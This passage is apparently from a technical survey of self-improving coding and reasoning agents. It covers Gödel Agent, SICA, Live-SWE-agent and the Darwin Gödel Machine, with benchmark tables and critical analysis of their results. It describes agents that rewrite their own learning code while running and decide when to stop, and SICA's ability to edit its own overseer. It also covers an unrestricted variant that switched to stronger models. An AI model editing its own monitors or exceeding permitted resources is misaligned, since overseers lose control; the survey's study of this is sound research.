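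El and colleagues calculated how many questions a discovered agent must answer before its cost per correct answer, including the search, falls below that of the best seed. Let D be the cost of the search, c the discovered agent's cost per question and p its share of correct answers, with c₀ and p₀ as the corresponding values for the seed. The two costs are equal when

(D + nc) / (np) = c₀ / p₀, which gives n = D / (p·c₀/p₀ − c).

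The search never pays for itself if the agent's cost per question has grown by at least as large a factor as its accuracy, because the denominator of the last fraction is then zero or negative.

With the parallel method, the search paid for itself after about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU, but never on MGSM or GPQA. With the other two methods, it never paid for itself on any benchmark. Accuracy rose most on MGSM, the math benchmark, from 38.4% to 51.8% in the parallel runs, but the cost per question rose even faster. This calculation treats all correct answers as equally valuable and suits tasks where a program can easily check the answer. Someone who needs the highest possible accuracy on a few important questions might still find the search worthwhile.

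## An agent that rewrites its own learning procedure while running: Gödel Agent

The designer in Meta Agent Search follows the same instructions in every iteration. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes that restriction. Its agent can rewrite both the code that solves tasks and the code that decides how to improve it, all while running. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but here a language model chooses the edits without proving that they help.

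### Two programs that change together

Yin and colleagues call the code that answers questions the policy, π. The learning procedure, I, is the code that turns feedback into a new policy. After each version, a utility function U scores the policy in its environment E, for example a set of math problems with known answers. If people have fixed the learning procedure in advance, an update is

π_{t+1} = I(π_t, r_t), where r_t = U(E, π_t).

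I has no subscript because it never changes. In Gödel Agent it does:

π_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g)

Here g is the goal stated in words, such as solving the given problems as accurately as possible. The current procedure takes the policy, its own code, the score and the goal as input, and produces a new policy and a new version of itself.

STOP's improver also rewrites itself, but STOP scores every candidate improver by running it on the same weak programs. In Gödel Agent, r_t measures only the policy, so an edit that makes the learning procedure worse doesn't change the score until it leads to a worse policy. Not testing the procedure separately saves a lot of computation, but it creates the problem that Chen and colleagues identified, which is that you can't tell from a rising score whether the procedure has improved.

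### The recursive loop

The initial learning procedure has two parts. A decision function gives the language model the agent's code, its latest score and the goal, and gets back a list of actions. An action function then carries them out. Four actions are essential:

- **Inspect itself:** read the current code of both the policy and the learning procedure.
- **Interact:** run the policy on the validation tasks and collect the score and other feedback.
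- **Update itself:** replace any part of that code with new code.
- **Continue:** call the main function again.

The main function is recursive, meaning that it calls itself. The program starts by reading its own code, scoring the initial policy and calling the main function, which requests a list of actions and carries them out. The "continue" action calls the main function again, starting a new round inside the current one. If an update has replaced the main function by then, the new round uses the new version. In the published algorithm, a run ends when a round finishes without a "continue" action, so the agent also controls when it stops.

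The agent changes its code by monkey patching, which means altering a program in memory while it runs. In Python, a running program can point a function's name to different code, and the next call to that name will run the new version. A call already in progress finishes on the old one. The agent therefore needs no restart and keeps its history and everything else in memory, but a bad patch damages the only running copy.

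The algorithm in *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has no step that tests an update before installing it. The project page describes a loop that keeps improvements and rolls back failures, but in the algorithm a rollback is an edit that the model has to choose. The prompt advises the model to restore the original state if a bug persists.

The researchers added four aids: a step for reasoning before acting, error handling, a tool for running code and a tool for calling a language model. The prompt also suggests techniques to explore, including debate between models, "step-back abstraction" (working out general principles before the details) and assigning roles. The agent therefore did not have to discover these three techniques unaided, and all three are among the hand-designed methods the study uses for comparison.

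### Results on four benchmarks

Yin and colleagues used the same four benchmarks as Hu and colleagues, with the same number of questions from each, and again had GPT-4o write the code and GPT-3.5 answer the questions. For each benchmark, they ran six separate cycles of up to 30 iterations, starting from a simple chain-of-thought policy. They took the other methods' scores from Hu and colleagues' paper.

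The table gives test scores (F1 for DROP, percentages for the rest). The intervals are approximate and apply to each score in the three columns before them.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent | 95% interval | Gödel Agent, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 | ±0.9 | 90.5 |
| MGSM (math) | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 | ±3.4 | 90.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 | ±3.2 | 87.9 |
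| GPQA (science) | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 | ±3.2 | 55.7 |

Gödel Agent scores clearly higher than Meta Agent Search only in math, where the difference is 10.8 points with an uncertainty of about 5. The differences of 1.3 points in general knowledge and 0.3 in science are well within the noise.

The 1.5-point lead in reading is just outside the stated uncertainty, but that uncertainty looks too small. With 800 questions, an interval of ±0.9 implies that scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of only 13 points. Many DROP answers are single numbers or names, which tend to score either 0 or 100, so the true interval is probably two or three times as wide, and the reading lead may be noise too.

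Even Gödel Agent's lead in math provides little evidence about the value of an editable learning procedure. The intervals account for chance in which test questions were used, but not for chance differences between search runs. When Hu and colleagues started Meta Agent Search with an empty archive, it scored 67.5 on MGSM, three points above Gödel Agent, although the agent that designed its candidates was fixed.

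The winning math policy is also surprisingly ordinary. It asks GPT-3.5 for five step-by-step answers, tells it to verify each step and returns the most common answer. This is close to self-consistency, which scored only 28.2 in Hu and colleagues' tests. Small differences in prompt wording or answer extraction may explain much of the gap between the two scores. In one of the agent's printed analyses, even a solver that makes a single model call gets 45% of the validation questions right. Running the older methods inside Gödel Agent's own framework would show how much of the gain came from the search.

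### The unrestricted version

In the main experiment, the agent could not use the internet or change the model that answered the questions. A second version without these restrictions scored far higher. Yin and colleagues attributed this mainly to the agent choosing to call stronger models, such as GPT-4o, on some tasks.

These scores therefore do not measure how much a better scaffold can improve GPT-3.5's performance. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported scores of 90.5 on MGSM, 88.7 on MMLU and 53.6 on GPQA for the model itself. The unrestricted agent scored within about two points of GPT-4o on these three benchmarks and well above it on DROP, where OpenAI reported 83.4. The test conditions were not identical, but replacing the model could account for nearly all of the gain on the first three. A fair test of the scaffold would compare the unrestricted agent with the original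 chain-of-thought policy running on GPT-4o.

### How often runs went wrong

Yin and colleagues also ran 100 optimization trials on MGSM to see how reliable the process was:

| Outcome | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Performance dropped temporarily | 92% |
| The final policy was worse than the initial one | 14% |
| The run terminated unexpectedly | 4% |

So almost every run got worse at some point, but most recovered. Gödel Agent has no archive like Meta Agent Search's, but it keeps a growing history of its work, which can help it return to an earlier policy or change direction. The unexpected terminations typically happened when the agent broke its own recursive improvement code. A fixed designer can't fail this way, because nothing it writes becomes part of the designer.

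Error handling probably kept the number of terminations low. When an action fails, the program skips the remaining actions in the list and passes the error message to the next round. In an ablation on MGSM, removing this mechanism lowered the final score from 64.2 to 49.4, and removing the reasoning step lowered it to 50.8. The score fell to 57.1 without the tool for running code and to 60.4 without the tool for calling a model. Yin and colleagues consider these last two effects minimal, since the agent can write both tools itself, but the 7.1-point loss without the code-running tool is larger than the uncertainty from the test questions.

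Repeated rewriting can produce strange policies. One from the 20th iteration of an MGSM run gives GPT-3.5 three "examples" that have answers but no problems, and a code comment mentions a "rabbit-proof syntax tactline". The policy requests only one answer, while the best MGSM policy takes a vote among five.

A full 30-iteration run of Gödel Agent cost about $15, compared with about $300 for Meta Agent Search. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to faster convergence, since the agent can change direction in response to feedback. Most of the remaining cost comes from having the model reprocess its growing history.

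GPT-4o wrote the edits in all of these runs. *Polaris* (Kakade, Srivastava and Karande, 2026) adapts the approach to small language models, using small code patches with checks. *From Frontier to Frugal* (Akbar, Qu and colleagues) tests Gödel Agent itself with Qwen and Claude Haiku, which are cheaper than the largest models.

### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player must combine four given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. Gödel Agent began one run with a policy that asked a language model for the solution. After six unsuccessful attempts to improve this policy, it replaced the model call with an ordinary search program. Yin and colleagues report that this program solved every puzzle.

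The search is easy for a computer because there are at most 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 sequences to check. The first step has 12 ordered ways to choose two of the four numbers and four operations to apply, the second has 6 × 4 options, and the last has 2 × 4. The new policy depends on whether GPT-4o can write the search program, and no longer on how well a language model does arithmetic without running code. Where such a program exists, the limits of the model that answers questions need not cap the score.

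However, the printed program has a flaw. Given 4, 6, 1 and 1, it finds a correct way to make 24, but instead of one valid formula it returns the steps 4 × 6, 24 + 1 and 25 − 1 in a row, followed by 24. Either the scoring accepted this format or the printed code differs from the version that ran.

In several other runs, the agent kept using a language model and improved the program around it. Checking answers with code raised performance by more than 10%, and retrying with additional data raised it by more than 15%. The project page reports an overall rise from 4% to 78% through successive edits.

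Yin and colleagues also varied the initial policy, from prompts that deliberately produced answers in the wrong format to Tree of Thought, a hand-designed method in which the model explores several partial solutions and drops the unpromising ones. Runs that started with strong policies leveled off quickly after small gains, while those that started with weak ones improved more but took longer and never surpassed Tree of Thought. This comparison apparently leaves out the run that switched to a search program. The researchers conclude that current models struggle to invent anything better than the best known algorithms. If so, the large gains came mostly from catching up with existing methods.

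The agent did edit its learning procedure during these runs. It added more detailed error reports, better logs and the ability to work on several improvements in parallel, and it removed redundant code. These changes are useful, but they are not a new way of learning. Yin and colleagues take a graph on the project page, which compares the agent with random sampling, as evidence that feedback directs the search, but an agent with a fixed learning procedure gets feedback too. None of the four ablations freezes the procedure while leaving the policy editable, so the experiments cannot show how much rewriting the procedure contributed. *Hyperagents* (2026) includes that comparison for a later system with an editable improvement procedure.

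## Always editing the best version so far: SICA

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) stores every version of its code as a separate program and tests each one, whereas Gödel Agent patches its only running copy. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) have the version with the best results so far edit its own code to make the next version. In their main run of 15 iterations, the score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

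### The loop

One iteration goes as follows.

1. The program runs the newest version on all the benchmark tasks and stores the results in the archive.
2. It picks the version with the highest utility so far. This version becomes the meta agent, and its code is also the code that it will edit.
3. The meta agent looks through the archive, decides on an improvement and implements it.
4. The edited code becomes the next version and goes back to step 1, even if the edit was a bad idea.

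A version that does worse than the best one stays in the archive as an example of what not to do, but it never edits anything.

The starting agent is more elaborate than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. A main agent hands work to three sub-agents, for coding, problem solving and reasoning. Each sub-agent returns only a summary, which keeps the main agent's prompt short during an editing session that can last an hour. The tools open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands, do arithmetic and summarize the archive. Another model call, the overseer, runs in parallel and watches for loops and digressions. It can warn a sub-agent or cancel it. Most of the system runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and the reasoning sub-agent runs on OpenAI's o3-mini. The agent can edit its tools, sub-agents and overseer.

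Robeyns and colleagues print the log of one editing session, which took about ten minutes. A sub-agent compared earlier versions, looked at the problems they had handled best and worst, and recommended a tool for summarizing changes to files. A coding sub-agent wrote the tool and fixed its bugs, and a second one tested it independently. The first coding sub-agent made some of its changes with a patching tool that the starting agent did not have, so an earlier self-modification was apparently already helping with this one.

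### A utility that counts cost and time

SICA's utility for a task combines the score (from 0 to 1) with the cost in dollars and the time in seconds:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300))

After 300 seconds the program cancels the attempt and halves its utility.

Suppose an agent uses $2 and 120 seconds on a task. Its utility is 0.85 if the answer is right and 0.35 if it is wrong. If the agent uses the same $2 and has a correct fix but is still working when time runs out, it gets (0.5 + 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.35, the same as for the wrong answer. An agent that gave up on every task immediately, at no cost, would get 0.5. The formula therefore weights speed heavily, and the version with the highest utility may not solve the most tasks.

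### The run, version by version

The main run used four benchmarks. Besides the 50 SWE-bench tasks, it included 50 questions from LiveCodeBench, which resemble competitive programming problems. The other two benchmarks used real code repositories. In one, the agent had to edit a file to match a later version, and in the other it had to find where the code defines a given name, or symbol.

In the table, scores are percentages, and cost and time are averages per problem over all four benchmarks. A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file.

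| Version | Edit | SWE-bench | File editing | Symbol search | LiveCodeBench | Cost ($) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (start) | 17 | 82 | 35 | 65 | 1.91 | 130 |
| 1 | Editor that picks an editing method | 14 | 87 | 32 | 62 | 1.71 | 124 |
| 2 | Cheaper tool for overwriting files | 17 | 92 | 31 | 58 | 2.45 | 151 |
| 3 | Diff-based editing | 22 | 82 | 33 | 64 | 1.84 | 127 |
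| 4 | Simpler tests for the diff checker | 38 | 88 | 31 | 54 | 2.70 | 148 |
| 5 | Summaries of relevant code | 30 | 89 | 31 | 59 | 2.17 | 135 |
| 6 | Clean-up of the editor's input | 37 | 96 | 31 | 64 | 2.21 | 134 |
| 7 | File tracking to verify edits | 33 | 92 | 35 | 58 | 2.15 | 135 |
| 8 | Shorter diff output | 27 | 93 | 33 | 64 | 2.03 | 129 |
| 9 | Symbol locator that parses code | 47 | 88 | 40 | 61 | 2.03 | 126 |
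| 10 | Special route for editing tasks | 46 | 87 | 41 | 66 | 1.77 | 107 |
| 11 | Special handling of large files | 44 | 89 | 43 | 70 | 2.25 | 130 |
| 12 | Locator that also uses text search | 44 | 91 | 38 | 64 | 1.58 | 104 |
| 13 | Diff output trimmed by context | 27 | 86 | 40 | 61 | 1.66 | 113 |
| 14 | Locator that parses only relevant code | 53 | 94 | 34 | 67 | 2.20 | 117 |
| 15 | Not named | 51 | 91 | 40 | 71 | 1.70 | 115 |

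The first two edits gave the agent better ways to change files, but its SWE-bench score did not rise. Diff-based editing in version 3 brought it to 22%. The jump to 38% then came with version 4, whose named edit only simplified some tests to make the code easier to maintain. It is hard to see how that could have helped with SWE-bench. With 50 tasks, the 95% uncertainty around a score of 38% is about 13 points either way, so luck may explain much of the jump. (Scores such as 17% and 53% are not even possible with 50 pass-or-fail tasks, so some tasks probably went ungraded or earned partial credit.)

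Versions 5 to 8 stayed below 38%. Version 9 then reached 47%, and this time the edit plausibly explains the gain. The edit added a tool that finds definitions by parsing Python code, and the symbol search score rose at the same time, from 33% to 40%. Robeyns and colleagues note that the agent may have exploited the fact that most tasks were in Python. The next three versions scored between 44% and 46%.

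Version 13 scored 27% and version 14 scored 53%, but version 14 was probably not an edit of version 13. Applying the utility formula to the averages in the table, with equal weight for each benchmark and no timeout penalty, ranks version 12 above version 13 and every earlier version. Version 14's edit also refines a file that belongs to version 12's symbol locator. If version 12 was the parent, the edit raised the score by 9 points, not 26, and the rest of the recovery came from not building on version 13.

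By the same rough estimate, the utility that SICA was maximizing rose only from 0.59 to 0.68 over the whole run, a much smaller improvement than in SICA's SWE-bench score. Version 4 ranks below the starting agent because it was the most expensive version. The estimate also implies that only seven successive edits separate version 15 from the starting agent, since the other versions were dead ends.

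Average cost per problem fell by 11% and average time by 12% between the first and last versions. The whole run cost about $7,000 in model fees.

The other benchmarks moved less. File editing was already at 82% and ended at 91%. Symbol search gained five points, but its data included symbols from libraries that were not installed, which held the score down. LiveCodeBench gained six points, or three questions out of 50. Its problems depend more on reasoning, so better tools for finding and changing code help less.

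The best SWE-bench scores came in the last two versions, so there is no sign that progress had stopped. But the best score so far had already stayed flat twice, for four iterations each time, and 15 iterations are too few to show whether the gains were shrinking.

### Little gain on reasoning tasks

Robeyns and colleagues also ran SICA on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. With its reasoning effort set to high, o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond, an average of 83%. The complete agent averaged 76%, and self-modification barely improved on that, although the agent's additions included a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist and an independent verifier for mathematics.

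In many of the logs, the main agent just passed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent, so most of the scaffold played no part in the answer. Some additions may have done harm. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude components meant to make a model reason can interrupt the chain of thought of a model already trained to reason.

They label the result "Agent Framework Saturation". *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) adopts the label in a survey of self-improving agents and reports that the scaffold brought no gain, comparing SICA's 76% with 87% for o3-mini alone. However, the 87% is for AIME only, while the 76% covers both benchmarks. SICA is 7 points below o3-mini's average across the two, not 11.

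SICA leveled off below the ceiling for its base models, although the word "saturation" suggests it had reached that ceiling. A very simple scaffold that sent every question to o3-mini and returned the answer unchanged should have scored about 83%, assuming the same effort setting, which is higher than SICA's score. It would also have been cheaper and faster than a scaffold with several sub-agents, so its utility would have been higher. The strength of o3-mini does explain why there was little to gain beyond that score.

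### Why early ideas shape later ones

Robeyns and colleagues found it difficult to get the agent to propose new, feasible and interesting ideas at every step. Each bad idea used up a long editing session and then a full round of benchmarks.

Early ideas also strongly influenced later ones, which were often variations on the same theme. The agent reads the record of past edits before choosing the next, but past failures did not reliably lead it to try something different. A run that began with a poor idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often produced worse suggestions from then on. Runs can therefore turn out quite differently. The project's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent* page, lists reducing this variance as future work. The published SWE-bench curve comes from a single run, so it is unclear whether 53% is a typical result.

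The 14 named edits in the main run cover a narrow range. Ten concern changing files, and the other four concern finding code. None gives the agent a new way to plan a fix or to check whether it works. The early edits may not be the only reason for this narrowness, because two of the four benchmarks directly rewarded file editing and symbol search.

Always editing the best version probably adds to the problem, because SICA never builds on an idea that lowers the utility at first. The Darwin Gödel Machine study tested a similar greedy rule in one of its ablations.

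### How much of the gain was repair?

SICA's starting agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and it had five minutes per task. In the README on Ecosyste.ms, the developers call this agent "minimal" and say it can "just about" edit its own code. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the short time limit probably lowered the initial scores, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower cost.

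Anthropic hand-wrote an agent with the same main model as SICA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). It had a short prompt, a shell tool and a file tool that replaces one string with another, the most reliable editing method Anthropic tried. This agent solved 49% of the full SWE-bench Verified. About 32 of the 36 points SICA gained therefore brought it level with an agent that had two well-designed tools. The remaining 4 points equal two tasks out of 50, far less than the uncertainty.

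SICA roughly matched the best human-designed agents using the same model, though those were more elaborate. As of April 2025, the best open-source system whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced was OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1. Zhang and colleagues report that it scored 53.0% on the full benchmark and 51.0% on the 200 tasks they used for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The comparison is a little unfair to SICA, which had to finish each task in five minutes. Anthropic's agent could continue until it had filled the model's 200,000-token context window, and many of its successful attempts took hundreds of turns. SICA's matching score is therefore more impressive than it looks, and running Anthropic's agent on the same 50 tasks with a five-minute limit would show by how much.

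SICA's rule has also produced gains with a longer time limit, though smaller ones. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simple agent that had two tools and an hour for each task. With GPT-5 writing the edits and GPT-5 mini solving the tasks, the score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 40% to 50%, or six more tasks. The run had a budget of 800 task attempts, but after 360, enough to test about six versions, the prompts for new edits repeatedly exceeded the model's context window. On Polyglot, with Qwen3-Coder models, the score rose from 20.3% to 25.4%. The original study used different base models, so the smaller gains can't be attributed to the longer time limit alone.

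## Building tools in the middle of a task: Live-SWE-agent

SICA's search mostly produced tools for changing files and finding code. Live-SWE-agent, released in November 2025, writes similar tools while it works on an issue, with no search beforehand. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 3 to 5 points on SWE-bench Verified with each of four base models. The agent discards its tools after every issue, so the gains can't accumulate from one issue to the next.

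### Two additions to a simple agent

Live-SWE-agent starts from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the base model only a shell. The model issues one command at a time. An attempt ends when the model submits its changes or reaches a limit of 250 steps or $3.

Xia and colleagues kept this loop and changed only the text that the model reads:

- The first prompt explains how to write a tool as a Python script and run it from the shell. It tells the model to make at least a simple editing tool, and adds that a tool need not be general as long as it helps with the current issue.
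- After each command, the model gets a reminder along with the output. The reminder asks it to look back over its work and decide whether a new tool would help. If the output is longer than 10,000 characters, the model instead gets a warning to be more selective, for instance by writing a tool that shows fewer lines.

Each command runs in a fresh shell session, but a tool is an ordinary file, so it stays available until work on the issue ends, and the model can revise it. This self-modification is narrower than SICA's or Gödel Agent's because the prompts and main loop stay the same. Xia and colleagues suggest that later versions could also rewrite the prompts and main loop during a task.

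One typical tool replaces, inserts or deletes lines in a file, and prints a warning if it can't find the text to replace. The standard shell command for such edits, sed, reports success even when it has changed nothing, so the model may carry on as if it had edited the code. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA both had to search for better ways to edit files. Live-SWE-agent's designers put that idea into the prompt, so the model only has to write the code.

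### One issue, step by step

SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified and has 731 public problems from 11 repositories in four programming languages. One repository is Open Library, a book catalog. Xia and colleagues describe a tool that the agent wrote for an Open Library issue involving MARC files, which libraries use to store catalog records.

1. The agent receives the issue and the code, and starts exploring with shell commands. At this point it isn't obvious that the issue calls for a special tool, which is Xia and colleagues' reason for not having the agent write all its tools at the start.
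2. The relevant test cases turn out to be MARC files. Some are binary, so basic shell commands don't display them in a readable form.
3. The agent writes a script called marc_analyzer.py. The script checks whether a file is XML or binary, loads it with the matching Open Library code and extracts the book's details. It then prints the title and languages, or "NOT FOUND" if a field is missing.
4. The agent runs the script on the test files to understand the problem, and can use it again to evaluate a possible fix. Because the script calls Open Library's own code, its output shows how an edit to that code changes the result.

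This tool would be useless in almost any other repository, so a search that scores agents by their average over many projects would be unlikely to keep it.

In another example, from a music server called Navidrome, the agent wrote a Python script that finds definitions, references and imports in Go files. It then solved an issue that the best earlier agent had failed to solve. One success doesn't prove that the tool was responsible, since results vary from run to run.

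### Scores and costs

The table compares the two agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task. Costs are averages per issue.

| Base model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Live-SWE-agent (%) | Gain (points) | Cost without tool-making | Cost with tool-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8 | 63.0 | 3.2 | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 3.4 | $0.28 | $0.27 |
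| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 4.8 | $0.56 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 | $0.46 | $0.48 |

The gains range from 16 to 24 extra issues solved. Any one of them could be partly luck, but all four comparisons showed a gain. Making tools adds little to the cost, and with GPT-5 it saved a cent per issue, probably because one tool call can replace several shell commands.

The 77.4% was the highest single-attempt score at the time, but part of that lead came from the choice of model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's agent scored 77.2%, above Live-SWE-agent's 75.4%. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google's agent scored 76.2%, slightly below Live-SWE-agent's 77.4%. The self-made tools therefore brought a minimal scaffold roughly level with the model developers' agents.

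On SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of the problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at $0.73 per problem. SWE-agent, a hand-designed scaffold of almost 7,000 lines, solved 43.6% with the same model, which is 16 fewer problems. The two agents differ in many ways besides tool-making, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

An ablation on 50 random issues from SWE-bench Verified separated the effects of the two additions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% without tool-making, 64% with only the instructions in the first prompt, and 76% when it also got the reminder after each command. Yet the reminder barely increased the number of tools, from 2.92 to 3.28 per issue. Xia and colleagues believe it leads the model to design tools that fit the issue better. The reminder might also help simply by making the model stop to review its work. A reminder that asked for reflection but didn't mention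 tools would show which explanation is right.

### Weaker and stronger base models

Xia and colleagues ran the same 50 issues with other models:

| Base model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Live-SWE-agent (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 44 | 14 | −30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58 | 64 | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 76 | +14 |

Tool-making hurt GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model, which went from 22 solved issues to 7. Its logs show that it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Zhou takes this to mean that a model needs a minimum level of ability before it can improve its own scaffold.

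Xia and colleagues also conclude that stronger models benefit more, but the results on the full benchmark of 500 tasks don't support this. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score without tool-making but gained 3.2 points, the same as GPT-5 mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.8 points, about a third of its gain on the smaller set of 50 tasks. There is strong evidence that a model needs a minimum level of ability to benefit, but no clear trend above that level.

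Later tests with newer models found no consistent benefit. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both agents as baselines for their own system, so they had no obvious reason to favor either one. They tested the agents only on bug fixes, 436 from SWE-bench Verified and 107 in Python from SWE-bench Pro. The table gives the percentage each agent solved.

| Base model | Verified, mini-SWE-agent | Verified, Live-SWE-agent | Pro, mini-SWE-agent | Pro, Live-SWE-agent |
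|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | 72.5 | 55.1 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.4 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 40.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2 | 72.2 | 57.9 | 52.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 75.5 | 72.7 | 48.6 | 55.1 |
| Average | 73.7 | 71.8 | 50.5 | 51.4 |

On average, tool-making lowered scores by 1.9 points on Verified and raised them by 0.9 on Pro. Individual results on Pro are very noisy. GPT-5.4 mini scored 4.7 points lower with tool-making on the 107 issues, but when Guo and colleagues ran it five times on 50 of them, it averaged 45.2% with tool-making and 42.4% without. The most consistent advantage was lower cost, which fell from $0.52 to $0.40 per issue on Pro and from $0.23 to $0.22 on Verified.

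Newer models may need less help with the shell. In tests reported in *XFlow* (2026), plain mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 77.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the same as Live-SWE-agent's best result from the year before.

The same models could still do better with a different scaffold. Guo and colleagues' own system writes a test for each requirement in an issue, runs the tests in a debugger and passes the findings to an unmodified mini-SWE-agent. With the same five models, it averaged 59.4% on the Pro issues, 8 points more than Live-SWE-agent, though it cost $0.64 per issue. The models didn't make comparable gains by building their own tools.

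### Comparison with offline search

Xia and colleagues compared Live-SWE-agent with three systems that improve an agent before putting it to use. All four attempted the same 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini. One of the three, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is a later system related to the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| System | Solved (%) | Search time before use (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0 | Did not finish (infinite loop) |
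| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 512 |
| Live-SWE-agent | 65.0 | 0 |

Live-SWE-agent solved 39 of the 60 tasks and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 34, but the comparison has no score for plain mini-SWE-agent. On the full benchmark, that agent solves 59.8% with GPT-5 mini, and tool-making adds 3.2 points. SICA's search started from an agent that solved only 40% of the 60 tasks. Much of Live-SWE-agent's lead may therefore come from a better starting scaffold.

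The cost advantage is much clearer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, tool-making adds 12 cents per issue, so the agent could work on about 180,000 issues before the extra cost reached the $22,000 spent on one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The two approaches can be combined. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) proposes evolving a good general agent offline, then letting it adapt to each issue as it works.

### What carries over to the next task

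Xia and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent as evolving "autonomously and continuously", but it does so only within an issue, where it can add or revise a tool at any step. It keeps no archive or lineage between issues and starts each one from the original scaffold, so changing their order would make no systematic difference to the score.

Live-SWE-agent therefore has no improvement curve across generations. Its progress within an issue isn't measured either, because the benchmark grades only the final patch. The only gain the experiments measure is the difference between runs with and without tool-making. Ren and colleagues describe self-improving agents as systems that turn experience into accumulated gains in capability. By that standard, Live-SWE-agent adapts to each task but does not improve from task to task. As future work, Xia and colleagues propose saving useful tools and insights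 for later tasks.

Other researchers have since tried this. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Yunjue Agent Tech Report*, built a question-answering agent that stores its tools and merges those that do similar jobs. Running on Gemini 3 Pro, it made only 97 tools for the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. It added tools more slowly over time, apart from a burst when the questions shifted from mathematics toward social science and other subjects.

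Li and colleagues then gave the agent these tools at the start of four other benchmarks. It needed 32% to 100% fewer new tools than when it started with none, but its scores rose by only 0.4 to 3.7 points.

Saving written lessons may help more than building tools. In *Learning from Repair Experience*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this on 430 security vulnerabilities with GPT-5 mini. An agent with only a shell fixed 81.2% of them, and Live-SWE-agent fixed 83.5%. Their system, EvoRepair, which summarizes each repair attempt and retrieves relevant summaries for later ones, fixed 90.5%. On the larger of the two test sets, it cost only 4% more than Live-SWE-agent.

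EvoRepair could return to unsolved vulnerabilities for up to 15 rounds, so some of its summaries came from earlier attempts at the same problem. But for the vulnerabilities in the larger set that EvoRepair fixed and the shell-only agent didn't, 82% of the summaries used in the successful round came from other vulnerabilities, so experience did carry over between tasks. The number of fixes usually came close to its peak within the first several rounds.

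In *PILOT in the Loop* (2026), one agent supervises another during a task and saves useful procedures and common mistakes for later. With two frozen models, the best scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose by 14.6 and 12.4 points, while the amount of text the models wrote per task fell by more than 40%. However, the system repeated the same tasks in every iteration, so some of the saved knowledge may apply only to them. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes another system that keeps what it builds, but leaves open whether such savings generalize and are worth the resources needed to produce them.

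## Branching from any earlier version: the Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA edits only its best version. The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in May 2025, instead keeps every version that can still edit code and can build on any of them. Over 80 iterations, its best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran it with individual components removed and released their logs, so other researchers can check whether better agents make better edits.

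### Choosing a parent

Each agent in the archive has a weight w, which depends on its score α (from 0 to 1) and on n, the number of its children that can still edit code:

w = s × h, where s = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1/(1 + n)

The program picks parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The factor s rises with the agent's score, most steeply around 50%. The factor h falls to a half after the agent's first working child, a third after the second and so on, which favors agents with fewer working children.

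Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | s | h | Weight | Chance of selection | Chance if children did not count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 17% | 6% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 48% | 33% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 35% | 61% |

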